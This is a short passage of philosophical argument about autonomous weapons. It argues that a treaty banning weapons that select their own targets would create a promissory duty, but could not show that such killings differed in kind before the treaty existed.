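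A treaty could, however, create a moral difference where there was none, just as promising to help a neighbor move creates a duty to help. If states promised not to use weapons that choose their own targets, an army that launched one would break that promise, and its enemies might have given up similar weapons because they trusted it. This objection would apply to version 4 but not to version 1, however accurate the weapon was. Because the objection depends on the treaty, it can't show that the two killings differed in kind before the treaty was signed.
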